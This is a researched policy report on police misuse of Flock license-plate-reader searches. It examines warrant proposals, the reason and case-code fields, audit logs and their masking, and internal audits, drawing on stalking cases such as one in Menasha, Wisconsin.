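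The Institute for Justice has campaigned hard for a warrant requirement. Its senior attorney Robert Frommer told Rankin and Lauer that the basic problem is that officers decide whom to search for and when. His colleague Michael Soyfer argues that giving every officer access to people's movements without requiring a warrant predictably leads to abuse. Schwartz and Cao (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, make the same demand in *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data*.

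Frommer also dismisses the milder alternative of having a supervisor approve each search. He argued in the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) that supervisor approval and log reviews would at most catch some offenders after the damage is done. That is a fair criticism of log reviews, but a supervisor can prevent a search by refusing it. The better argument for requiring a judge's approval is that a judge is independent, while a supervisor may be a friend of the officer or the one doing the stalking.

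The courts have not settled whether the Constitution already requires a warrant for Flock searches. In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma became the first to rule that a Flock search had violated a driver's Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). A federal court in Virginia had earlier ruled for Norfolk, reasoning that the city's cameras do not capture all of a person's movements. Residents have appealed, and the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) supports their argument that the program is a search.

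Police object to warrant requirements mainly because of the delay. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Fairfax County, Virginia, who now advises agencies and technology vendors, told The Washington Post that officers usually need plate information quickly and that a warrant requirement could slow the response to an active threat. If a child has just been abducted, an hour spent on paperwork could matter a great deal. The Colorado Association of Chiefs of Police was concerned that requiring warrants for data sharing would slow agencies that need to coordinate against car thieves and traffickers who cross jurisdictions.

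Most warrant proposals try to meet this objection with exceptions. Colorado legislators considered a bill in 2026, SB26-070, that would have let police search without a warrant in some emergencies. Its sponsors first proposed requiring a warrant for data more than 24 hours old, then raised the threshold to 72 hours to win over law enforcement, according to Vail Daily. The Institute for Justice (2026), which had supported the bill, announced that the sponsors dropped it on April 29.

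An emergency exception answers much of Quinn's objection, and it would not cover an officer tracking a former partner. A time window is riskier, and its exact wording matters. If police need a warrant only for data more than 72 hours old, the officer in the example above can search every three days and build a complete record of someone's movements without a warrant. Denver7's *Bipartisan bill requiring warrants for license plate reader searches moves forward* described the rule differently, saying police would need a warrant once 72 hours had passed since someone reported a crime. Under that version, an officer with no reported crime to investigate would always need a warrant, unless he cited someone else's case.

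Warrant rules could also fail to cover the misuse of alerts. Wheeler would require warrants for historical searches but treats alerts on a wanted car separately. In Florida, a deputy allegedly added an actress's car to a watch list in a competing system called Guardian, then sped after her to pull her over. A rule that covered only past sightings would not have prevented this.

A warrant law also wouldn't physically stop anyone from typing in a plate. Wheeler, who favors warrants, concedes that his proposal would not by itself prevent officers from stalking partners, and he also wants outside auditors and clear penalties. Officers in these cases were already breaking their departments' rules, and some were allegedly committing crimes. A warrant requirement would be an access control only if it were built into the software.

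A Flock spokesman told The Washington Post that the company isn't "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant." Flock can't decide whether a judge should approve a search, but it already requires an offense type for every search, so it could presumably add a required field for a warrant number, with an emergency override. An officer could still enter a false number unless Flock or the agency checked it against court records.

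## The reason an officer must give for a search

Flock requires officers to enter a purpose for a search, but it doesn't require a judge's approval. The entry can take three forms, which people often don't distinguish in public arguments about Flock.

Suppose an officer is looking for a car that fled an accident. He can type anything in the reason field, from "hit and run, Main Street" to "inv." He can also choose hit-and-run from the offense menu and enter the accident's case code, which most logs label "case number." A supervisor who later sees "inv" learns almost nothing. The menu choice shows her what the officer said he was investigating. Only the case code lets her find a record outside Flock and check whether there was an accident and whether anyone mentioned that car.

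### How the requirements changed

Until late 2025, Flock required only the typed reason. Agencies outside Illinois had been searching the state's cameras for purposes that Illinois law forbids, and Flock cut off 47 of them (Flock Safety, 2025). On June 12, 2025, it also launched a keyword filter. If an officer's reason contained a term that suggested a banned purpose, the system left Illinois cameras out of the search.

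Flock applied similar filters in California in July 2025. By November 17, any police customer in the country could turn them on, according to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025). The filters cover immigration enforcement and reproductive care but not stalking. It is hard to see how they could cover stalking, since an officer following his former wife has no reason to type that as the purpose of his search.

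The filters were also easy to get around. The ACLU says officers soon found that the filters accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason. Flock said it did not store or log the prohibited queries. If that is right, an officer who typed a banned word and then tried again with "investigation" left only the second attempt on record.

Flock Safety introduced case codes as an option in the summer of 2025. On July 15, the company said agencies would "soon" be able to require one for every search (Flock Safety, 2025). Langley later dated the launch to July, so it must have come in the second half of the month.

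Flock next introduced the offense menu, in the week of December 10, after Thomas (2025), in *Policy Pulse*, had promised it for November. Flock's email to California police gives December as the date there, but the change was not specific to California. Thomas announced it for every plate search, whether of an agency's own cameras, a whole state or the country. *Disproportionate by Default*, by van Pelt on Have I Been Flocked, dates the change to January 2026. A rollout over several weeks would explain both the December and January dates.

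On August 13, 2026, Flock announced that it would require case codes for all police searches by the end of the year. Agencies will be able to bypass the requirement in an emergency, but Flock will flag each of those searches for the administrator to review. The deadline has not passed as of early December, so agencies may still let officers search without a code.

Langley explained the delay in The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). He said he had hoped state and local lawmakers would require the optional safeguards, but they had not. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project at New York University welcomed the case-code requirement but saw no reason Flock had not included it from the start. He also thinks the law should require it, so the public does not have to rely on one company's choices.

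### What officers entered

Most of what outsiders know about the reasons officers give comes from network audits, logs that cover other agencies' searches. A single public-records request for one can reveal searches by hundreds of departments. A nationwide search can appear in the logs of thousands of agencies, so the samples overlap, and adding their totals together would count some searches more than once.

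The largest study is by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which examined 11.4 million searches from across the country over six months. Dave Maass, its director of investigations, gave the main results in the Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff's Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025). For about 14.5% of the searches, or roughly 1.65 million, officers gave only the word "investigation" as the reason. That is a far larger gap in the record than the 22,743 searches (0.2%) for which they typed only dots.

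The Wisconsin Examiner counted the search reasons entered by the Waukesha County sheriff's office in logs from January 2024 to July 2025. Staff entered only "investigation," or an abbreviation or misspelling of it, for more than 6,700 searches, and the letter "f" for 806. Other reasons included "freddy" and "hunt." A spokesman said these terms related to investigations, some still active, and would not explain them. He added that deputies must document their use of Flock in their reports. The Examiner could not check this because the case-number column in the logs it received was blank.

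A Virginia law that took effect on July 1, 2025, requires police to report the specific purpose of their searches. The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism at WHRO analyzed 200,000 searches by nearly 150 agencies between that date and October and found reasons such as "CJ," "T," "tres" and "123" (*Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7*, 2026). Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice told the center that many entries had too little information to judge whether the search was legal.

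The Institute for Justice obtained a longer record through its lawsuit against the city of Norfolk. Officers gave "cj," "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. This figure slightly overstates the problem, because "stolen" at least names a possible crime. The same records show that one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and that nobody noticed.

In Washington State, RANGE Media (2025) and the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights reviewed 2.3 million searches of Spokane County's cameras from the first half of 2025. Officers entered reasons such as "xxxx," "law," "visits" and "welfare" without a case number. In 15 searches, the reason was some version of "bad guy." One of these had a case number, and in 11 others an officer in Mississippi entered "NA" in the case-number field.

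All of these searches predate the offense menu. The best evidence on what happened afterward is Larson Newspapers' *594 agencies run 3.8M searches of Prescott PD's ALPRs*, which covers January through June 2026. Of 3,830,002 searches of the Prescott, Arizona, police department's cameras, only 32 lacked an offense category. The Dallas police department ran the most searches, so the menu had reached agencies well beyond California by then.

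The menu ended dots and blank entries in the category field. But Flock made the typed reason optional at the same time, and about 1 million of the Prescott searches, or 26%, had none. Nearly half of the Prescott searches had no case number. In Coconino County, also in Arizona, 53.8% of about 3.3 million searches over a similar period had no case number.

Officers who pick "Other" from the menu must still type a reason, and some typed "Other." The Arizona Daily Sun, which Larson Newspapers quotes, found searches in the Coconino logs with the reason "Other Other" and no case number.

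Searches could also go through when officers honestly entered a minor reason. In 2026 EFF looked for reasons that had little to do with serious crime. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether families lived in the school district, often entering just "RV" for residency verification. Officers at 26 agencies searched over noise complaints, and some of those searches covered more than 6,500 camera networks. Apart from the keyword filters, the reason field only recorded a purpose, and whoever read the log had to judge whether it was good enough.

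### What a vague reason proves

A vague reason is weak evidence of misuse, because officers doing ordinary police work also enter vague reasons. On July 1, 2025, a driver in Norfolk fled from police and hit an officer with his car. Police ran nearly 900 searches for his plate that day, all for the same legitimate purpose, and entered about a dozen different reasons, including "123," "inv," "NPD" and "assault on LEO." Brad Lehmann, who teaches criminal justice at Virginia Commonwealth University, told VCIJ at WHRO that vague entries may come from poor training or from officers taking a shortcut on paperwork.

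In four months, a deputy in Northampton County, Virginia, ran more than 500 searches on over 100 plates, citing "suspicious activity" or a "suspicious vehicle." His sheriff admitted that the wording was too general but said the deputy worked on drug cases and was checking cars that visited suspected dealers. That explanation is plausible, but nobody could confirm it from the log, because an officer looking up acquaintances out of curiosity could have entered the same words.

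Officers who misused the system entered reasons that looked routine. *Menasha officer sentenced for abusing Flock as statewide reckoning continues* (Holmes, 2026) reports that Josue Ayala, the Milwaukee officer who tracked two people, entered "investigation." This was the most common reason in Wisconsin. In Echols County, Georgia, state investigators accused a woman of using the sheriff's Flock accounts to look up people she knew. Van Pelt found that the account had run 691 searches with only three reasons, most often "Case."

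Frank McGrath, a sheriff's deputy in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, entered "suspicious" as the reason when he searched for his girlfriend, who was also a deputy. He was off duty and gave no case numbers. A lieutenant noticed the unusual searches and confronted him. McGrath tried to mislead the lieutenant, then admitted what he had done. He left the sheriff's office. As of August 2026, a criminal investigation was still open and prosecutors had not charged him.

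So many honest searches look like these that a reviewer who relies on the reason alone has little chance of finding the dishonest ones. If she questioned every search marked "investigation," she would spend nearly all her time on legitimate police work, and few agencies have the staff for that. The more carelessly a department fills in the field, the harder it is to spot one officer's improper searches.

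In Joplin, Missouri, repeated searches were a better clue to misuse than the reasons officers gave. Residents in a group called Deflock Joplin sorted the city police department's search logs by how often, and over how long a period, officers had looked up each plate. One user had searched for one plate almost 400 times and another almost 150 times, and had run nearly a quarter of the department's searches in 2025, according to KSMU's *Joplin residents investigating city's use of Flock Cameras* (2026). The group then asked the city for records about that officer. In January 2026 the department announced that it had found misuse and let the employee go.

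The reason an officer enters can also make a search look worse than it was. When EFF asked police in Davidson, North Carolina, about a search marked "Employment Background," the chief called this a poor choice of words. He said the search concerned a possible violation of a protective order, which a background check had turned up.

Officers may also write less when the reasons they give are publicized. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyping terms for Romani people in their searches. When EFF asked police in Irvine, California, about their searches, a representative said the department could "use a case number or use a different term." A case number would have made those searches easier to check, but a different term might only have hidden the stereotyping.

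### The "welfare" searches in Menasha

One case shows how each kind of entry would work against an officer willing to lie. In October 2025, Cristian Morales, an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, used his police account to look for his ex-girlfriend's vehicles while off duty at his home in Appleton. He gave "welfare" as the reason, as if he were checking that someone was safe. Holmes counts seven searches, each covering between 15,234 and 92,702 cameras, and none had a case number.

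Morales's ex-girlfriend suspected that he was tracking her and went to the Appleton police. When officers confronted him, he admitted the searches and blamed desperation, bad judgment and lack of sleep. Police arrested him on suspicion of stalking in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with misconduct in office, according to WTAQ.

Morales pleaded no contest under an agreement with prosecutors, but the judge rejected their recommended sentence and in August 2026 gave him six months in jail followed by three years of probation. TMJ4's *Former Menasha officer jailed after Flock misuse conviction* reports that Morales's lawyer asked the court to release him on bond during an appeal, arguing that similar defendants had received lighter sentences. Ayala, for example, got a year of probation and no jail.

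The reason field did not stop Morales. Officers often make genuine welfare checks, so the reason he entered would not have looked odd to anyone reading the log, and a keyword filter would not have caught it.

Flock introduced the offense menu about two months after Morales's searches, but it would have made little difference. "Welfare Check" is one of the choices, as van Pelt showed with searches by the sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas. Prescott's officers picked it 661 times in the first half of 2026. An agency's administrator can remove categories from the menu, but if Menasha had removed "Welfare Check", Morales could have chosen "Other" and typed "welfare" as before.

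A required case code would have forced Morales to make up a number, borrow one from another case, or claim an emergency. Flock had been offering this requirement as an option for about three months, but Menasha evidently had not turned it on.

The emergency bypass might have suited him best, since a welfare check can easily be urgent. Under the rules Flock has announced, his search would presumably have gone through immediately and then been flagged to the administrator. He would still have learned from the first search where the car had been. But an administrator who asked that day which call had prompted the welfare check would have found none, and could have cut off his access before the other six searches. Instead, the case depended on his ex-girlfriend noticing that something was wrong.

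A false reason can still help expose an improper search later if it is specific enough to check. "Investigation" is almost impossible to disprove, but someone can check "welfare" against the department's calls. A case code is more specific still. This fits the deterrence Langley described to The Washington Post (2026), when he said officers should know that "if you use this tool, you will be held accountable." But Morales ran his searches even though, as he told investigators, he knew they were wrong.

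### Whether a case code makes lying harder

The Post reported in August that policing experts and civil-liberties advocates had named requiring case numbers as one of the two changes most likely to help. In misuse records it reviewed, some officers often searched without giving any details that tied the search to a criminal case. Maass had complained to the Wisconsin Examiner in 2025 that Flock had no baseline requirement that a search relate to a case.

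The argument for a code is that a false reason takes more work to give and is easier to expose. An officer can type "inv" in a second, and it doesn't refer to any case. An officer who cites a case has to pick a particular one, and a colleague can open the file and see that it concerns a burglary across town. Lying also gets harder with each search. If Steffman had needed a code every time he searched for Bakely's car, he would have had to cite one case for more than a year or keep switching between cases. *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026) reports that Flock's audit software looks for this switching, such as an officer searching for one plate under several case numbers.

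In its August statement, the ACLU called the case-code requirement an ineffective voluntary measure that Flock was now making mandatory. It argued that officers had easily gotten around earlier requirements to give a reason, and that the menu only gave them "a list of acceptable purposes" to choose from, whether accurate or not. Until an independent evaluation shows otherwise, the ACLU expects the new requirement to fail too.

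This objection is strong against typed reasons and menus, as the Menasha case shows. It is less convincing against case codes, because the ACLU's examples, such as "hehehe," come from the free-text field. Unlike those entries, a case code can be checked against records outside Flock, but this helps only if someone checks it. If the case-code field accepts any text, it works the same way as the free-text reason field.

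Rankin and Lauer reported that before a search runs, officers will have to enter a code from their agency's records system that ties the search to a specific case. Flock has not disclosed whether it will check the codes. Langley did not say in his announcement whether Flock's software will look for the code in the records system, or whether the plate has to be connected to that case.

Before the mandate, the field seems to have accepted almost anything. Van Pelt reports in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* that in late 2025 someone pasted in a whole police report on a fatal hit-and-run. In Prescott, Larson Newspapers first examined a log in which asterisks covered the case numbers, and all of the police department's own searches appeared to have one. The uncensored version showed that 101 of those 8,778 searches had no real case number. Officers had entered words such as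 "test," "demo," "training" and "UNK," for unknown.

Almost 99% of searches by Prescott's officers had what looked like a real case number, compared with about half of all searches of Prescott's cameras. Officers can apparently enter a code routinely and keep using the system, which is mildly encouraging. But the newspaper did not match the numbers to case files, so some could belong to unrelated cases. Langley called results from agencies that already required codes "promising" but published no figures.

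A code gives more protection the more strictly the software checks it. The table lists some possible checks, from weakest to strongest, and what an officer would need to get past each one.

| What the software checks | What a dishonest officer would need |
|---|---|
| The field is not empty | Any text, such as "test" |
| The code has the right format | A made-up number |
| The code exists in the agency's records | The number of any real case |
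| The case is open and assigned to the officer | One of his own current cases |
| The plate appears in the case file | A case that already involves the target's car |

Only the last check would reliably have stopped Morales, unless he had written his ex-girlfriend's plate into a police report. That would have been much more serious than typing "welfare," and it would have left a false record in his own department's files. Checking that the case number exists would have stopped him from inventing one, but any officer can find the number of a real case.

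The strictest check would also get in the way of honest police work. After a shooting, a detective may want to search for a plate within minutes of a witness remembering it, before anyone has written it down. Some calls, including real welfare checks, may never become criminal cases. To allow for this, Raleigh accepts either a case number or a dispatch number, so a supervisor still has a record to check.

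Flock could avoid most of these delays by letting the search run and flagging it if the plate is still missing from the case file a few days later. It already plans to treat emergency searches in a similar way. An officer would still get his first results, but he would have to expect a question about them soon afterward. Flock would need a connection to each agency's records system, which could be expensive for a small department with old software.

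Langley told the BBC that he had come to agree with the ACLU and EFF that an active case number "should be required" for police searches. EFF replied in *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) that it still wants a warrant at a minimum. Even a case number that matched the plate would not stop an officer who opens the case himself, or who has a real case involving someone he knows.

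## The audit log: what it records and who can read it

Whatever reason an officer gives, true or false, Flock stores it in the audit log with the other details of the search.

### What an entry contains

Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs* has a table of 13 audit log fields for each search, with example values for an invented officer in an invented town.

| Field | Invented entry | Meaning |
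|---|---|---|
| ID | 7c41e0d2 | Identifies this search |
| Name | Dana Reyes | The account holder |
| Org Name | Elmford GA PD | The officer's agency |
| Camera Count | 412 | How many cameras the search covered |
| Time Frame | Oct. 7 to Nov. 6, 2025 | The period of plate readings searched |
| License Plate | ABC1234 | The car she looked for |
| Reason | Welfare check | The purpose she gave |
| Case # | (blank) | The case code, if any |
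| Filters | (blank) | Limits such as color |
| Search Time | Nov. 6, 2025, 03:14:09 UTC | When she ran the search |
| Search Type | Lookup | The tool she used |
| Text Prompt | (blank) | A description of a vehicle in words |
| Moderation | (blank) | Apparently for screening such descriptions |

The log uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so Reyes ran this search at 10:14 p.m. Georgia time on November 5. A supervisor who forgot to convert the time would think she had searched in the middle of the night. The log has no separate column for the offense type, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Dropdown Reasons*.

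No field records what the search found, so a reviewer can see that Reyes searched for a car but not whether she learned where it was.

The search log also leaves out changes to hot lists. When an officer adds a plate to a custom hot list, Flock records it in a separate event log, along with new users, sharing changes and other administrative actions. A reviewer who reads only the search log could miss an officer who gets alerts about his former wife's car without searching for it.

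### Whether anyone can alter the log

Flock has called its log tamper-proof, permanent and immutable, a claim that nobody can change an entry after Flock has stored it. To protect a stalking victim, the log also has to be complete and accurate, and someone who would recognize misuse has to be able to read it.

If an officer enters "welfare" as his reason for searching for his ex-girlfriend, the log entry is false even if nobody alters it. Even an unaltered, truthful entry such as "looking for my ex" protects no one if nobody opens the log.

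Flock Safety wrote in May 2026 that audit records "cannot simply be erased when someone makes a bad decision." This seems to be true for the officers who run the searches. Steffman was a police chief, and his searches were still in the logs when state agents investigated.

Flock can change what agencies see in the log. In December 2025 it masked several fields in network audits, and the change seems to have applied to old entries too. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (Van Pelt, 2025) includes rows for searches from 2024 with "REDACTED" in place of the officer's name and the plate. Flock may still hold the originals, but an agency that had not already downloaded its log could no longer read those fields.

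Some entries also change for no known reason. A reader of Have I Been Flocked noticed this in the public logs of police in Iowa. Van Pelt, in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, then compared eight downloads of the West Des Moines log from March 16 to April 4, 2026. Each download covered the previous 30 days, so two downloads a day apart should have matched for 29 of those days. Instead, between 2.6% and 7.1% of the overlapping entries changed. Overnight on March 23, seven searches disappeared and seven others from the same dates took their place, with different IDs and times.

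A small difference in the logged time can change how a search looks. If an officer's shift ends at 9:30 p.m., a search at 9:00 looks routine, but one at 9:45 suggests personal use.

Van Pelt thinks Flock may be compiling the log from several databases that are not all available each time. That seems more likely than tampering, because most of the new entries had the same reason and camera count as the ones they replaced, and someone hiding misuse would gain little from such a swap.

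West Des Moines publishes that log for residents, but agencies' internal logs may have the same problem. San Jose police exported the same 21 days of their network audit on February 10 and March 4, 2026. About 13% of the records had changed between the two exports, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Data update* (2026), which lists the cause as unknown.

Flock could make such changes to the audit log easy to detect by giving each agency a hash of each day's log. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different hash. The agency could later recompute the hash from the log and check whether it matched the original.

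### Whether the log is complete and true

Each log entry names the account holder, so when officers share a login, the entry can name the wrong officer. The reason given for the search is whatever the officer chose to enter. After police in Texas searched for a woman who had had an abortion, Flock reviewed its logs and said it had found no credible case of police using the system to locate women seeking health care. The ACLU objected that Flock could have established only that no officer had logged that purpose.

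The log may also be missing searches. In a June 2025 statement that van Pelt quotes, Langley wrote that Flock permanently preserves each search in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras were searched. If so, all the agencies that share nationally should have the same national searches in their logs.

For June 2025, Van Pelt found in *Secret Searches* that logs from several agencies together contained 1,907,643 distinct records of searches that each covered more than 50,000 devices. The largest single log held only 382,998 of these, about a fifth.

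Some of the four-fifths that seemed to be missing from that log may have been in it with different wording. The site treats two records as different if they differ by one character, so an agency that shortens "Investigation" to "Inv" before releasing its log creates what looks like an extra search. Van Pelt concluded that some logs lacked searches and that others recorded the same search differently. In some records, officers at agencies in two states appeared to have searched for the same plate under the same case number.

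Flock has admitted to a gap in its records of sharing settings. Police in other states had access to some California agencies' data, and Flock could not always determine why, "due to earlier limitations in technical logging" (quoted in Van Pelt, 2026, *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed*). The admission concerns changes to settings and does not show that Flock failed to log searches.

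### Who can read which log

Flock Safety's *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* says there are "no anonymous searches." That is true for the agency whose officer ran the search, if officers do not share accounts. The agency that owns the cameras sees much less, and the public sees even less.

| | Organization audit | Network audit | Transparency portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | The officer's own agency | The agency that owns the cameras | Anyone |
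| Officer's name | Full | Shortened until December 2025, now masked | Not shown |
| Plate | Shown | Masked since December 2025 | Not shown |
| Typed reason | Shown | Apparently still shown | The agency decides |
| Case code | Shown | Apparently still shown | The agency decides |

Because of the masking, police may not know who is using their cameras. In Dunwoody, Georgia, the network audit contained 606 searches over five months by an organization called "Flock Intelligence," which is not a police department. According to Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, asterisks covered the operators' names, filters and case numbers. None of these searches appeared in Dunwoody's organization audit, because they came from outside the department.

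A transparency portal is a public web page where an agency can publish its policy, its sharing partners, figures on its use of Flock and a log of its searches. Langley reported that more than 1,500 agencies had one by August 2026. Until late October 2025, the search log always included the typed reason and never the case number. Agencies can now show either, both or neither. Thomas justified the change by noting that officers often type sensitive details about active investigations. If an agency hides both, residents can learn little more from the log than when its officers searched.

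### How drivers came to look up their own plates

Police departments are public bodies, so residents can use public-records laws to request their audit logs, which departments can download as spreadsheets.

Van Pelt, a software developer in rural Iowa, created Have I Been Flocked from such releases. He found some on MuckRock, a website for filing records requests, and got others from people who had requested them. Have I Been Flocked requires contributors to show that an agency released the file, according to its *How to Submit Audit Logs*.

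Most departments remove the plates before releasing a log, but by January 2026 at least four had released logs with nothing removed, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. One file held more than 700,000 searches from June 2025 alone. These mistakes let drivers type in a plate and see who had searched for it, when and for what stated reason. Bakely discovered the extent of Steffman's searches this way.

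The site's database held 93 million records when van Pelt (2026) wrote *FBI Circulates Bulletin*, but for any given month he had logs from only about a dozen of some 6,000 agencies. A driver who finds nothing on the site therefore cannot be sure that nobody searched for her.

A match also needs checking, because differences between logs can make one search look like two. The site also has to guess officers' full names, because network audits used to shorten "John Smith" to "J. Smi." It compares the short form with police employment records and starts at 90% confidence. If a John Smith and a Jane Smith both work at the agency, it splits that evenly, giving each 45%. Have I Been Flocked's *Name Resolution Methodology* (2025) advises anyone who needs certainty to request the records from the agency.

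In September 2025 Flock advised departments to consider removing plates, reasons and case numbers from the audit logs they release, and to consider whether they could charge a fee up front, according to a guide that Have I Been Flocked quotes.

### What Flock removed in December 2025

On December 9, 2025, Flock told police customers that it would cut back the network audit. *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures* (Colwell, 2025) listed the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description and the typed reason among the fields to be removed. Colwell, a senior vice president at Flock, wrote that agencies would still see which agency had searched, the date, the offense type and a unique ID for each search.

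He gave January 31 as the planned date, but an officer answering a records request wrote that Flock had already removed names, plates and vehicle descriptions on December 11. According to 404 Media, Flock could have masked the plates only in the copies that departments give to the public, but it withheld the names and plates from the departments themselves.

The logs seem to have kept the typed reason, despite Colwell's email. Thomas wrote the next day that network audits included reasons and case numbers. The Prescott logs from the first half of 2026 still contained typed reasons, and in November 2026 Have I Been Flocked listed the reason and case number fields for network audits.

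Names and plates were still masked in that November list, so Flock has apparently not restored them. Langley did not mention doing so when he announced the new safeguards in August. Yet in a February 2026 email from Flock Safety to California police, Colwell had described each instance of data sharing as "fully visible at all times" through Flock's interface and audit logs.

Organization audits kept their names, plates and reasons. A department can still investigate its own officers as before.

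### Officer safety and the loss to victims

Flock said it removed the fields to protect officers and active investigations. Police had raised similar concerns. In December 2025 an FBI agent forwarded a bulletin from a Houston intelligence center about Have I Been Flocked, warning that the site revealed officers' work schedules and that suspects could use it to learn that police were investigating them, then retaliate. The bulletin offered no evidence that anyone was using the site this way, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'*.

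Investigations are at risk even if nobody retaliates. A drug dealer who found his plate in a log could change cars or leave town.

The logs also exposed private information about people whom police had searched for. Van Pelt reported that an officer in Houston had entered a person's name, birth date, phone number and an assault offense in a search, and that Flock passed the entry on to more than 3,000 agencies. The EFF had also obtained unredacted logs but chose not to publish them, to avoid exposing people under surveillance.

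Van Pelt replied that Flock could have limited the length of the text fields to stop officers from pasting in whole reports. That would have helped with the longest entries, but a name and birth date would still fit in a short field.

Flock also tried to get the site taken down. A company working for it sent complaints to two of van Pelt's web hosts, accusing him of violating intellectual property rights. One host, Cloudflare, found insufficient evidence and refused to act. In an email to the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, Langley described the records requests as part of a "coordinated attack" on Flock and the police. The chief, Jim Williams, answered that residents were asking legitimate questions and called it "democracy in action." Staunton canceled its contract days later.

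The December change hurt victims most. Van Pelt had set up the site partly so that people could find out whether an ex was tracking them. The site can still show older searches, but new network audits don't include plates. A woman whose ex began searching for her plate in 2026 would probably find nothing, unless his department released its organization audit with the plates included.

Agencies that share their cameras also lost a way to spot stalking. Suppose an officer in Elmford searches a neighboring town's cameras for one plate 60 times in a month. That town's police could once have sorted their log by plate and seen all 60 searches together. Now they see 60 searches from Elmford, mixed in with the rest, and cannot tell that all 60 were for the same car.

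Few agencies seem to have checked the log. Capitola's police chief did not know that Steffman had searched her city's data, although the log still included names and plates at the time. Van Pelt estimated that a town reviewing every nationwide search would have around 150,000 to check each week, and he had never heard of one department asking another to explain a vague reason for a search.

Under the new system, a department suspicious of a search is supposed to call the agency that ran it and give the search ID. Someone there can then find the full entry in the organization audit. This works only if the masked entry looks odd enough to prompt a call and the person who answers is honest, and a call about Steffman's searches in the summer of 2025 could have gone to Steffman himself.

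### Ways to protect both officers and drivers

Flock could hide identities without hiding repeated searches by replacing each officer's name and each plate with a code that stays the same from one search to the next. Elmford's neighbors would then see that user 4471 had searched for plate 90213 on 20 nights without a case number. They could ask Elmford about the searches without learning who the officer was or who owned the car.

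Repeated searches for the same plate suggest stalking. A code for the officer alone would not be enough to identify them, because a busy detective may run hundreds of searches for different cars.

Flock has already used codes in place of officers' names in its public portals. Have I Been Flocked worked out some of the names by matching the times and reasons of searches with those in network audits that still had shortened names. By December 2025 the codes had disappeared from the portal logs. Flock Safety's *How Flock Builds Transparency into Public Safety Technology* (2026) still lists an "anonymized user identifier" among the fields a portal can show, but West Des Moines's portal showed only asterisks in that field in March 2026.

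With names now masked in network audits too, such codes would be harder to match to officers. But if Flock computed the plate codes from the plates with a known formula, anyone could run every possible plate through the formula and compare the results. There are about 78 billion seven-character combinations of letters and digits, few enough for a computer to try. Assigning the codes randomly would prevent this.

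Codes would help a reviewer, but a driver still wouldn't know that someone had searched for her. Flock or the police could notify her after a delay, perhaps 90 days, unless a supervisor confirmed that an investigation was still open. In Bakely's case, a notice 90 days after Steffman's first search would have reached her about 10 months before he stopped.

Notifying everyone would be expensive and would alert some suspects in cases that had stalled but not closed. Limiting notices to plates that one officer searched repeatedly without a valid case code would avoid much of both problems. Someone other than the officer would have to approve any further delay, or the officer could keep postponing the notice.

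The notice would also have to go to the registered owner, who may not be the person driving. If an officer is tracking his wife and her car is registered in his name, he would receive the notice instead of her.

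## Review of searches by the police agency itself

Only Flock and an officer's own agency can now routinely see both the officer's name and the plates he looked up. The agency's supervisors can also open case files, check who was on duty and question him. But The Washington Post found that many departments did little to oversee their officers' searches, and some experts suspect that many of the logs go unread.

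### What an audit consists of

Someone in the agency has to export the organization audit and choose which searches to examine. In Albemarle County, Virginia, the coordinator of the plate-reader program, or someone the coordinator picks, does this at least once every 30 days, according to Albemarle County Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs)* (2025). Virginia State Police's *ALPR Auditing Guidelines* (2025) call for a new extract of the vendor's data on the same schedule, in a spreadsheet or another format the agency accepts.

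Agencies differ on how many searches to examine. *Four police agencies, one state law, four different sets of rules* (Belmore, 2026) compared four agencies in Alexandria, Virginia. Two had adopted the State Police's model policy, which requires audits to cover at least 5% of searches, data downloads and vehicle stops. The city's police department wrote its own policy, which requires an audit every 30 days but sets no minimum, so a reviewer could check ten searches a month and still comply.

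The reviewer then compares each search with other records. The Henrico Police's *Automatic License Plate Reader* policy, in Virginia, requires officers to enter an offense, the suspicion behind the search, and a case or call number. Its sample entry is for a car whose owner reported it stolen. A reviewer could look up the report by its number and check whether it concerns a stolen car with that plate. The duty roster would show whether the officer was working, and the registration might show that the car belongs to someone at the officer's address.

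Reviewers can much more quickly check whether the officer filled in every field. This catches carelessness, but an officer who looks up his ex-wife's plate under the case number of a real burglary will pass.

### What one reviewer can get through

A police agency can have a large number of searches to review. In 2026, Atlanta Mayor Andre Dickens ordered an audit of the city police department's Flock searches for the year so far. Abusaid (2026) reported that September, in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, that there were 115,578. If they cover about eight months, Atlanta's officers run roughly 14,400 searches a month.

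The table estimates how long one person would need to review a month of those searches, using assumed times per search. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month.

| What the reviewer checks | Assumed time per search | All 14,400 searches | A 5% sample (720) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fields are filled in | 5 seconds | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| The case number exists | 1 minute | 240 hours | 12 hours |
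| The case file explains why the officer wanted that plate | 5 minutes | 1,200 hours | 60 hours |

Atlanta would need seven or eight full-time reviewers to check the reason given for every search against a case file. One person could check a 5% sample in a week and a half.

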